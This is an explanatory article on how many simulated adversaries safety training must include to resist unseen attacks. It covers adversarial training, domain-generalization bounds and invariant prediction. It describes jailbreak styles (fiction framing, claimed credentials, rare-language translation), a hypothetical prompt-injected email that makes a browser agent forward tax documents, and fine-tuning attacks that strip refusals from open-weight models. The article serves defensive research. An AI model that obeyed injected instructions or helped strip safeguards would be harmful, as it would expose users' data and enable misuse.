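# How many simulated adversaries safety training must see to resist unseen ones

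## Training against simulated adversaries, and what there is to count

Developers use adversarial training to make a machine-learning model harder to attack. They attack the model during training and teach it to behave well under those attacks. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories and can be fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use the method against people who try to get harmful help from a model that should refuse. Each attack in training comes from a simulated adversary, meaning an attacker that the developer runs or imitates. Later, the model will face real attackers, and some of them will do things the developer never tried. The method therefore relies on resistance carrying over from simulated adversaries to unseen ones, which raises the question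 of how many simulated adversaries are needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists adversarial training on diverse attacks as "a standard but flawed defense".

### An inner attack and an outer repair

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and each training step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Adversarial training adds an attack before each adjustment. In the inner step, the developer holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the example that raises the loss. In the outer step, the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed example. The developer then repeats the search, because a different attack may now raise the loss more.

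Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as a single objective, which became the standard one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input such as a picture, y for its correct label, 𝒟 for the distribution that the examples come from and L for the loss. The attacker can add any change δ from the set S to the input. For each input, the inner "max" gives the highest loss that an allowed change can cause. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of these losses over the data as small as possible. Without the inner "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

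The protection this training offers depends on S, the set of allowed attacks. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel by at most a small fixed amount. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, then by definition no allowed attack fools the network, but an attack outside S still might. Even robustness within S is hard to confirm, because nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly for a large network. Developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the input back whenever a step leaves S. The network therefore learns to withstand the attacks this search finds.

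More simulated adversaries can help with either gap, and the two are easy to confuse. A second search method over the same S brings the developer closer to the true inner maximum, which is how Mądry and colleagues interpret training against multiple adversaries. An adversary that makes a different kind of change enlarges S.

Adding a small number to a pixel has no direct counterpart in a sentence, so for language models it helps to write the objective more generally:

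$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{a \in A} H(\theta, a) + \lambda\, C(\theta)\right]$$

A is now the set of attacks of any kind, H measures the harm the model does under attack a, C measures how badly it performs on ordinary tasks, and λ sets their relative weight. The second term is necessary because a developer could make a model perfectly harmless by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless.

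Testers usually report H as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under attack. If a model fulfils four of 100 such requests, the rate is 4%.

### Where an adversary can act

The most familiar attacks use the prompt, the text that a user types. In a jailbreak, the user words a forbidden request so that the model fulfils it anyway, for instance by presenting it as part of a story. To simulate this adversary, a developer generates such prompts and trains the model to refuse them.

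When a model works as an agent, reading mail or clicking links on someone's behalf, an attacker can also plant text in its environment. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, describes a hypothetical case in which a stranger sends an email telling the agent to forward tax documents, the user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, and the agent reads the email and obeys it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Its victim is the user, who in a jailbreak would be the attacker. Anthropic trains its Claude models to resist such attacks by placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model when it identifies them and refuses to comply.

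An attacker who has a copy of the model can change the model itself rather than the input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call changes to the weights or activations "model tampering attacks". Activations are the intermediate values a network computes while producing an answer. The main example is fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing.

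Fine-tuning comes in a full and a light version. One layer of a language model keeps many of its weights in a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, and full fine-tuning may change every number in it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, proposed freezing W₀ and training only a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with

$$W_0 + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. Take d = k = 4,096 and r = 8. Full fine-tuning then adjusts about 16.8 million numbers in the matrix, and LoRA adjusts 65,536, or one for every 256. Hu and colleagues wanted to make legitimate adaptation cheap, but the saving is just as useful to an attacker.

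A developer can simulate this adversary too, with some extra computation. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, checks how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

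### Four things to count

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests under three styles of jailbreak. One presents the request as fiction, one claims a professional need for the answer, and one translates the request into a rarely used language. A generator writes 200 prompts in each style. The simulated attacker may reword each prompt up to ten times and keeps the version that works best. During training, the developer produces the whole set four times, each time against the current model.

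The number of simulated adversaries this chatbot has met depends on what counts as an adversary. Three, 600 and 2,400 are all fair answers, and someone who counts every rewording could claim 24,000.

The three styles are attack families, sets of attacks of one kind that differ in details. The 200 prompts are instances within a family. Adding instances covers more of the variation within a style already in the training data, but adding stories, however many, does not expose the model to translated requests.

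The ten rewordings are the attack budget, which determines how strong each simulated adversary is. For a fine-tuning attack, the budget is the training steps, data and computing power. With fixed resources, a larger budget for each adversary means fewer adversaries. A developer who can run 6,000 rewordings per round could try ten on each of 600 prompts or a hundred on each of 60.

The four rounds count how many times the attacks were renewed. An attack that worked on the model in the first round may do nothing to it by the third, and replaying it won't show the developer any weak points that have opened up since. OpenAI renews its attacks continually. It trained a second language model to attack its browser agent, lets that model test injections in a simulator, and retrains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

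Researchers do not agree on where one family stops and the next begins, which makes published counts hard to compare. Tamirisa and colleagues test against as many as 26 adversaries, but many of these are fine-tuning runs that differ in settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the optimizer or the dataset. In *TamperBench*, a collection of tests for tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count nine threats and vary the settings within each. Che and colleagues list full fine-tuning and LoRA as separate attacks, and fine-tuning on harmless text as another. If all fine-tuning on harmful data forms one family, many of the 26 belong to it. Counting 26 adversaries is not wrong, but a reader who takes them for 26 different kinds of attack will greatly overestimate how much the test covers.

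### What makes an adversary unseen

The word "unseen" also needs a careful definition. After the invented chatbot has finished training, a tester could ask the generator for a 201st fiction prompt. This attack is unseen because the prompt wasn't used in training, but it belongs to a family that was. A good result indicates that the model has learned to handle the style rather than just memorized 200 texts.

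The tester could instead keep the fiction style and allow the attacker a hundred rewordings where training allowed ten. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries and about 63% in a hundred. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries. When Anthropic reports this rate for its browser agents, it adds that the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and that the rate is the share of attacks that succeeded.

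A tester who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, or who fine-tunes the weights, is using a new family of attack. To resist such attacks, the chatbot would need to have learned something they share with the three styles it was trained on, such as the harmful purpose behind the wording. The training objective doesn't require it to learn this if recognizing the three styles is enough to lower the loss.

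Research on image classifiers makes a similar distinction. A survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, separates performance on new pictures under the same attack from performance against unseen attacks. Unseen attacks include both different types of perturbation and larger perturbations of the same type. These two kinds of unseen attack are worth separating for language models, because a larger budget is the easiest thing for an attacker to obtain. Someone who holds the weights can train for longer, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) note in *A Few Steps Further*.

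Nobody can test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use known attacks left out of training as stand-ins. Such a held-out attack can be unseen in any of these senses, and the strength of a claim of resistance to "unseen attacks" depends on which sense applies.

How the attack is chosen also matters. Suppose there are twenty styles of jailbreak, and the chatbot refuses every request under nineteen of them but fulfils 90% of requests under the twentieth. A user who picks a style at random succeeds 4.5% of the time, while one who knows the weak style succeeds 90% of the time. In the notation above, the first rate is the average of H over A and the second is the maximum. Theorems about how many training domains suffice, where a domain is roughly the data that one adversary produces, concern adversaries drawn at random from a fixed source.

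Real attackers need not choose attack styles at random. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines an adaptive attacker as one who modifies the attack to counter a particular defence's design and spends considerable resources doing so. The paper contrasts this with the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. If training leaves one style in twenty open, an adaptive attacker has to search for it, so how close they get to the maximum depends on their budget. But such training protects much less against this attacker than the 4.5% suggests.

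### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this applies to any model, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for attacks, filter requests and deploy a retrained version to every user at once, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download, gives up most of these options on release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer can still publish a corrected version, but this protects only those who choose to install it, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

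The safeguards are also easier to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful uses, undo its earlier safety training or delete the code meant to prevent misuse. In Zloczower and colleagues' account, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then examines the released weights and controls every later update, including how many there are. The developer therefore has to set the families, instances, budgets and rounds of renewal in advance, while the attacker's budget is not fixed. The developer also does not find out which new families appear, because it can no longer see how people use the model.

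Tse and colleagues point out, however, that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But a single one could strip the safeguards from a model and pass the altered copy on to everyone else.

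## How many domains suffice when new ones come from the same source

The question is easiest to answer when the attacks a model faces after release are drawn at random from the same source as its training attacks. If a developer needs many simulated adversaries in this case, they are unlikely to need fewer against people who choose their attacks.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, worked out how the required number of domains grows in this setting. Domain generalization means training a model on several domains so that it also works on new ones without further training. Their motivating example was a medical method that researchers develop at a few well-funded institutions and doctors elsewhere use on populations that nobody studied. A safety developer has much the same problem, since a model trained against simulated adversaries must also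 resist unseen ones.

### What the learner has to achieve

A domain is a probability distribution over labelled examples. For the invented chatbot in the previous section, an example could be a request labelled with the correct decision, to refuse or to answer. Each adversary creates its own domain, which mixes disguised harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything also makes errors.

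A hypothesis is a rule that gives a decision for every request. The learner picks one hypothesis h from a set H, which might contain every function that a given network can compute. The error err_D(h) is the probability that h decides wrongly on a random example from domain D.

The domains themselves come from a source P, a distribution over domains. The learner gets data from n independent draws and must then cope with new ones. Dwork and colleagues set a threshold τ for tolerable error and ask how often a new domain exceeds it:

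$$\mathrm{Er}(h)=\Pr_{D\sim P}\left[\mathrm{err}_D(h)>\tau\right]$$

This quantity is the failing share. The domain sample complexity is the smallest number of training domains, n, with which a learner can reduce the failing share to a chosen level γ with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for unlucky draws of training domains, which can mislead any learner.

A low average error would be a weaker goal, because a model could average 0.25 by being perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong about every example in the rest.

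The theorem's one substantial assumption is that H contains a hypothesis with an error of at most τ − α on every domain, where α is a margin. (Strictly, the error must be slightly lower, to leave room for measurement error.) With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, some hypothesis in H must have an error of at most 20% on every domain. The theorem makes no assumption about how similar the domains are.

### How separately domains can fail

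Suppose that for any combination of domains, H contains a hypothesis that does well on those and badly on all the others. A hypothesis's success on the training domains would then be no evidence that it does well on a new one. The domain shattering dimension, d, measures how many domains H can split in this way.

Formally, H shatters a set S of domains if, for every subset E of S (including the empty set and S itself), some hypothesis h in H satisfies

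$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)<\tau-\alpha \;\text{ for every } D\in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h)>\tau \;\text{ for every } D\in S\setminus E$$

The dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. In a small example with the same τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the chatbot's developer has only four models to choose from.

| | Error on fiction prompts | Error on translated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
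| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Model 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All four combinations of success and failure occur, so these models shatter the pair and d is at least 2. It is exactly 2, because shattering any three domains would take eight models and there are only four.

If Model 2 is removed, every remaining model that handles fiction also handles translation, so a developer who tests only on fiction and picks a model that passes also gets resistance to translation. The dimension falls to 1. It also falls to 1 if Model 2 stays but its error on translated prompts is 0.25, because an error between 0.2 and 0.3 counts as neither success nor failure.

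### The bounds, with some numbers

The learner in the theorem follows a min-max rule. It measures every hypothesis on every training domain, notes each one's worst result, and picks the hypothesis whose worst result is best. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its failing share is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They also prove that no learner can guarantee a failing share below the order of

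$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

"Of the order of" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on d, n or δ. The table sets these constants to one, d to 10 and δ to 0.05, and uses natural logarithms.

| Training domains | Upper-bound form | Lower-bound form |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

These figures are not forecasts, because the true constants are unknown and the choice of d = 10 is arbitrary. The proof of the lower bound does contain one explicit constant. Its term in d is d/(16n), which would give only 0.0006 at n = 1,000. The columns also differ widely, with the upper form needing about 100,000 domains to reach the failing share that the lower form reaches at 1,000.

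Whatever the constants are, the failing share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of domains, and doubling the dimension roughly doubles the number needed. Greater confidence requires few extra domains. Cutting the risk of an unlucky draw from 5% to 0.05% raises the numerator of the upper form at n = 1,000 from about 480 to about 485.

### Why the number depends on d

A single hypothesis that fails on 5% of all domains has at most a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.6%, of passing on all of 100 random training domains. If the developer had fixed this hypothesis in advance, 100 domains would almost certainly be enough to reveal its failures.

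But the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the training domains, and if H contains enough bad hypotheses, one of them will probably pass by luck. Adding up these chances over all of H doesn't work, because H may be infinite. Dwork and colleagues instead imagine drawing a second set of n domains and count the possible patterns of passes and failures across all 2n. Hypotheses with the same pattern are interchangeable in the argument, so only the number of different patterns matters.

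There could be as many as 2²ⁿ patterns, but a lemma from earlier work shows that far fewer are enough when no shattered set has more than d members. The number needed is then about n raised to a power of order d log n. A hypothesis with a failing share above γ will probably fail on more than γn/2 of the second n domains. In that case, a random split of the 2n domains leaves no failure in the training half with probability at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ. The upper bound comes from multiplying this probability by the number of patterns and requiring the product to stay below δ/2. The first term in the numerator is the logarithm of the number of patterns, which is of order d log² n.

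One of the two logarithms comes from the margin. A hypothesis whose error lies between τ − α and τ neither passes nor fails, and the lemma has to fill in these undecided entries. In ordinary learning theory, every entry is yes or no, and the number of patterns grows only as nᵈ.

The lower bound comes from a source with rare domains. Almost every draw is a domain on which all hypotheses are perfect, so seeing it teaches the learner nothing. Dwork and colleagues spread the remaining probability, 4γ, over d domains that H shatters. Each of these has two possible versions with conflicting labels, and a coin toss decides which one the source contains. No hypothesis does well on both versions, so the learner can only guess about any rare domain it hasn't seen. In n draws it sees on average at most 4γn of them, and unless it sees about half of the d, it guesses wrong on too many. An attack source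 with many rare, unrelated styles would have the same problem, and no training method could make up for never having seen a style.

The bounds do not match exactly. The lower bound applies to a stricter error threshold, which is just above 0.22 for τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1. It also requires adding a few domains to the original family, and can be false without them. For example, if the learner knows the original family in advance and no two of its domains share an input, it can work out the right decisions for each domain beforehand and needs no training domains, however large d is.

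### How large d can be

The classical measure of a hypothesis class is its VC dimension, the largest number of single inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in every way but cannot do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Dwork and colleagues show that d is at most on the order of the VC dimension times log(1/α), and that some classes need that many domains. So any class that can be learned on a single domain from a finite amount of data can also generalize across domains from a finite number of them.

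This ceiling is of little use for a large neural network, whose VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. For a language model, the ceiling is therefore in the billions. The result is useful in practice only if d is much smaller than the ceiling, which happens when domains resemble one another.

The theorem uses a distance to measure how closely two domains resemble each other. This distance is the largest difference between a hypothesis's errors on the two domains, among all hypotheses whose error is at most τ on at least one of them. If there are K reference domains such that every domain in the family lies within α/2 of at least one, then d is at most K. This is because two domains within α/2 of the same reference are at most α apart, so no hypothesis can have error below τ − α on one and above τ on the other. A shattered set can therefore include at most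 one domain from each reference's neighbourhood.

This also suggests a way to decide what counts as a separate attack family, which the published counts do not settle. Two attacks belong to the same family if no available model resists one but clearly fails against the other. By this standard, twenty fine-tuning runs with different learning rates might be one adversary or several, depending on whether some model can block the runs with low learning rates but not those with high ones. Like the VC dimension, d is hard to compute, and Dwork and colleagues leave methods for estimating it to future work.

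*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that may return several candidate labels. It counts a domain as a success when the predictor includes each true label often enough, using a pass mark without a margin. With two or more input features, even linear predictors can then shatter any number of domains, so no finite number of training domains guarantees that results on them carry over to new ones. The key step in the proof uses domains on which a pass and a failure differ by an amount that roughly halves with each domain added. Any fixed margin rules out this construction once there are enough domains, which fits the log(1/α) in the ceiling on d.

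A finite number of domains can also suffice without a margin if the domains are restricted. Tsibulsky and colleagues show this for the case where the inputs for each label follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions whose spread has the same shape in every domain. The number of domains needed then grows in proportion to the number of input features. No one knows whether jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks obey any comparable restriction.

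### How pooled training can pick the wrong model

The usual way to train on several attacks is to pool all the examples and minimize the average error. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. One hypothesis has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. With τ = 0.3, the second hypothesis fails on half the domains, while the first fails on none.

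More training domains do not help, because the second hypothesis has the lower average error. The learner must minimize the error on the worst domain, which requires a record of which adversary produced each example. A developer who merges all attack data into one unlabelled file loses this information.

It is less clear how often pooling does harm in practice. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) argues that pooled training is enough if the developer limits the model's complexity and tunes it by leaving out one domain at a time. The paper's results on DomainBed, a standard collection of tests for domain generalization, support this. But DomainBed's data sets have at most six domains each, too few to reveal a model that fails on one domain in twenty.

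In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) trained models on up to 192 domains, well beyond six. The domains were versions of ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label to a degree that varies between domains. With four domains, pooled training reached 67.0% accuracy and a method that gives more weight to the worst domain reached 67.1%. With 192, both reached 74.4%. The test used a single domain in which colour carried no information, so it could not show how either method's failures spread over many domains. Still, these experiments suggest that pooling often avoids the bad failures that the counterexample proves are possible.

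### More adversaries or more data from each

In the same experiment, the gains from new domains shrank quickly. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so 75% is the highest accuracy any method can be expected to reach on the test domain. Pooled training came within about eight points of this limit with four training domains, within two points with 20 and within 0.6 points with 192. Part of the gain may come from the extra images that each new domain added. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar curve on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, with test error below 10% at 20 training domains and below 5% beyond 50. The domains in both problems differ in only one or two simple ways, so these counts are weak evidence of how many jailbreak styles a chatbot's safety training must include.

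Wang and colleagues prove that a learner trained on few domains cannot guarantee a small average error, even with unlimited data from each. For the hardest sources, the error above the best possible falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of domains, so halving it takes at least four times as many domains.

The opposite trade is possible up to a point. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers pooled training on E domains with N samples from each, and derives a minimum for N of the form

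$$N\;\ge\;\frac{a}{E}+b$$

where a and b depend on the target error, the required confidence and the complexity of the hypothesis class. The first term shrinks as domains are added. The second is a floor that no number of domains removes. With Zheng's illustrative settings and a target of 0.1, a is about 921 and b is 50.

| Domains | Minimum samples per domain | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 971 |
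| 10 | 142 | 1,421 |
| 100 | 59 | 5,921 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 50,921 |

Beyond about a hundred domains, each additional adversary in this example requires about 50 more samples and barely reduces the number needed from the others. The formula omits a positive term, so it understates how many samples the bound requires. Solving the bound exactly gives about 1,940 samples for one domain and 91 each for a hundred, with the same minimum per domain. Zheng reports no experiments. The result concerns average loss, and the bound for new domains adds a term for the difference between training and test distributions, which more data does not eliminate.

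For the worst domain, the saving depends on what the learner has to estimate. Dwork and colleagues give a sample size per domain of order (v + log(n/δ))/ε², where v is the VC dimension, n the number of domains, δ the allowed probability of failure and ε the permitted measurement error. This rises slightly as domains are added, because the learner needs accurate error estimates for every hypothesis on every domain at once.

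*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs fewer samples to do well on the worst of k given domains, but it makes no claim about new ones. The method needs about (v + k)/ε² samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. With v = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and constants of one, this is 10,100 samples per domain for ten domains and 200 for a thousand, approaching 100 as more domains are added. The method takes more data from domains that are currently hard, much as OpenAI prioritizes the injections that currently succeed against its browser agent.

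The method returns a random mixture of hypotheses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a single model. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding one fixed hypothesis in H can take about vk/ε² samples, or 100,000 per domain in the example, which eliminates the saving. A company that runs its own servers could in principle answer each request with a model picked at random from the mixture. But if the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can inspect every model in the mixture and use the weakest.

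### From domains to adversaries

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) already treated attacks on image classifiers as domains in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, reasoning that each type of attack produces its own distribution of altered images. The theorem applies to attacks only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them, and some hold better than others.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. The hypothetical chatbot was trained on three jailbreak styles, with 200 prompts in each. If each style is a domain, n is 3, and the upper bound is far above one, so it guarantees nothing. If each prompt with its rewordings is a domain, n is 600, but the source is now the prompt generator, and the guarantee covers only what else that generator would write. Relabelling the same data cannot give the developer both a large n and a broad source. Developers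 also have no distribution over all jailbreak styles to sample from. They take styles from published lists and from one another, so a thousand simulated attacks may contain far fewer independent draws.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that work on domain generalization usually assumes fixed training domains, whereas in adversarial training the attacks change whenever the weights do. But the central argument uses only each hypothesis's error on a domain. A domain could therefore be an attack procedure, such as "search for 100 steps with this method", and a model's error on it could be the rate at which the procedure beats that model. The bound in terms of d would still hold, provided that the developer drew the procedures independently. A developer who invents each new attack by studying where the current model is weak does not meet that condition. The ceiling based on the VC dimension would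 not carry over even with independent draws, because it assumes that the examples stay the same for every model.

The proof uses the assumption that one robust model exists only to ensure that the learner finds a hypothesis with error below τ − α on every training domain. Developers can check this directly. If their model meets the threshold, the guarantee follows whether or not some ideal model exists. If no amount of training achieves it, either the optimizer is poor or no such model is available. The latter is a serious possibility for open-weight models, because an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could retrain any network to do anything. The assumption can therefore be true only if the attack budget is capped for the whole family of adversaries.

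A tolerable error of 0.3 would also be far too high for a safeguard. Suppose the developer wants at most 1% errors and some model achieves less than half of that, which leaves a margin of at most about 0.005. Compared with a margin of 0.1, log(1/α) rises from 2.3 to 5.3, so the ceiling on d little more than doubles. The measurement error must also shrink, and if it goes from 0.05 to 0.0025, the number of samples needed per domain rises 400-fold under the formula with ε². By this estimate, a stricter target increases the data needed from each adversary far more than the number of adversaries needed.

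Suppose the developer has simulated 1,000 adversaries and the failing share is at its lower bound of 0.013. An attacker who draws attacks at random from the same source needs about 77 tries on average to find one that works. At the upper bound of 0.48, the average is about two. Even at 0.013, the attacker does far less work than the developer did, because the developer must cover d independent kinds of failure and the attacker needs only one.

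The theorem limits the error on each domain separately, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a real attacker can try several attacks on the same input and keep whichever succeeds. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of all harmful requests, each has a success rate of only 10%, but someone who tries all ten always gets an answer.

An attacker who chooses attacks more cleverly than at random succeeds more often, but the increase is easy to bound. If the attacker uses no attack more than w times as often as the training source does, the chance of picking one that works is at most w times the share of the source's attacks that work. If that share is 1% and w = 20, the chance is at most 20%. The bound is useful only when w is modest, and no finite w exists if the attacker uses an attack that the training source never produces.

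## When new attacks lie outside the training range

Training can guarantee resistance to attacks that its source never produces only if something stays the same when the attack changes. The training data must then show how everything else can vary, and a few very different attacks may show this better than many similar ones. Zheng cites earlier work in which a model trained on only a few domains can do well on new ones if those domains differ enough.

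### Features that keep their meaning

Invariant prediction assumes that some features of an input have the same relation to the label in every environment (this literature's word for a domain). Spurious features predict the label in some environments and mislead in others. The learner should use the invariant features and ignore the spurious ones. For the invented chatbot, an invariant feature might be what the answer would enable someone to do. A fictional setting is spurious because most stories in a jailbreak data set disguise harmful requests, while most stories from novelists are harmless.

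Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of this situation. The label y is +1 or −1, here for harmful and harmless requests. In environment e, the spurious features are

$$z = y\cdot\mu_e + \text{noise}$$

where μ_e contains one number per spurious feature, giving the direction and strength of its link with harm in that environment. The invariant features follow the same formula with a mean that never changes. The learner sees only a mixture of all the features and has to find out which are which.

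Suppose there are three spurious features (fictional setting, rare language and claimed credentials), each with noise of variance 1, and two training environments with means (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Harmful requests tend to be fictional in the first environment and in a rare language in the second. A classifier that adds the first two features, which is the direction (1,1,0), has an average score equal to the label y in both environments, with the same noise. The sign of the score gives the right label 76% of the time. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this sum from an invariant feature. In a new environment with mean (−1,−1,0), where fictional and rare-language requests are mostly harmless, the average score is −2y and the classifier is right only 8% of the time.

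Adding environments helps only if the direction (1,1,0) gets a score other than 1 in at least one of them. An environment with mean (0.3,0.7,0) does not help, because the direction still scores 1 there, as it would in a thousand environments that lie between the first two. In an environment with mean (2,0,0), where a fictional setting is twice as strong a sign of harm, the direction scores 2, which shows that its score varies between environments.

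In general, a direction p looks invariant if p·μ_e equals the same number t in every training environment e. With d spurious features, p and t together make d + 1 unknowns, and each environment adds one equation. If there are at most d environments and their means are linearly independent, some misleading direction satisfies every equation. For example, if an environment with mean (0,0,1) is added to the original two, the direction (1,1,1) still scores 1 in all three. Ruling out every misleading direction therefore takes at least d + 1 environments.

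### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 as a way to find invariant features with a neural network. The network consists of a feature extractor Φ and a final classifier β. Training minimizes the average loss R over the E environments, on the condition that β is the best final classifier for each environment separately:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e$$

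The condition is meant to exclude spurious features, since the best way to use them usually differs between environments. But in the example above, the best way to use the direction (1,1,0) is the same in both environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens generally when there are too few environments. They assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of the features and that the learner has unlimited data from each environment. If there are more environments than spurious features, then barring coincidences among the environments, every useful solution that meets IRM's condition relies on invariant features alone. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the means are linearly independent, some solution that relies on spurious features meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant classifier. IRM then selects the wrong classifier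 even if the optimizer works perfectly. When the spurious features are strong enough, a classifier that uses only them can make fewer training errors than the best invariant one.

By this count, a developer who can think of 500 incidental properties of a prompt, such as its length, tone or language, would need 501 suitably different environments. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) lists "sufficient and diverse domains" among the conditions for invariant prediction to work.

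Even this number gives no protection if the mixture is not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that draws a large ball around each training mean. It uses only invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it also uses spurious features, as a classifier from ordinary training would. With 1,000 spurious features and balls whose radius is 22% larger than the typical distance of a point from its mean, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside, so this classifier scores almost the same on the training objective as an invariant one. But in an environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every input falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed and strong enough, the error can exceed 97%.

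This proves only that such a classifier exists, and real training may not find it. But the objective does not prevent training from finding it unless the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones. In that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well.

### How the count can become logarithmic

Other methods get more information out of each environment. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) presents one that needs d + 1 environments for d spurious features when it compares feature means, but only about d/k + 1 if the data have k classes. With 500 spurious features and ten classes, that is 51 environments instead of 501, so finer labels can partly replace environments. An earlier paper, *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), also compares covariances, which measure how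 much features vary and how they vary together. Under its data model, the number of environments needed then doesn't grow with the number of spurious features.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of training environments needed to roughly the logarithm of d, with a method meant to resemble the feature-matching algorithms practitioners use. The method divides the training environments into groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances agree across all environments, and discards the rest. It then repeats the search on the combinations it kept, using a new group each time. A spurious combination may match across one group by chance but is unlikely to match across the next as well.

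Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so removing 1,024 of them takes about ten rounds. In the proof, the number of environments per round grows at most logarithmically with d, a factor the headline count omits.

This improvement depends on several conditions. The features must follow bell-shaped distributions and mix linearly, and the learner must have unlimited data from each environment and know how many invariant dimensions there are. For each label, the invariant features must have the same distribution in every environment. Most importantly, the covariances of the spurious features must contain a random part drawn anew for each environment. Environments then differ in many ways at once, whereas in the earlier model they differed only in their means and overall noise levels.

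Richer environments are not enough by themselves. Chen and colleagues show that under the same conditions, both IRM and ordinary training can still fail with d or fewer environments. They also describe a method that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends closely on the assumed model. In a test with 32 spurious and three invariant features, they trained on three to 15 environments with 1,000 samples each. Iterative feature matching had the highest accuracy for a given number of environments.

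Attack data would rarely meet these conditions by accident. Two hundred fiction prompts from one generator probably share their length, tone and formatting, and a second batch would share them too. A developer could imitate the random part by varying such properties independently in each data set. Keeping the invariant features fixed is harder, because attackers who use different methods may also have different goals.

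### Mixtures of known attacks and attacks beyond them

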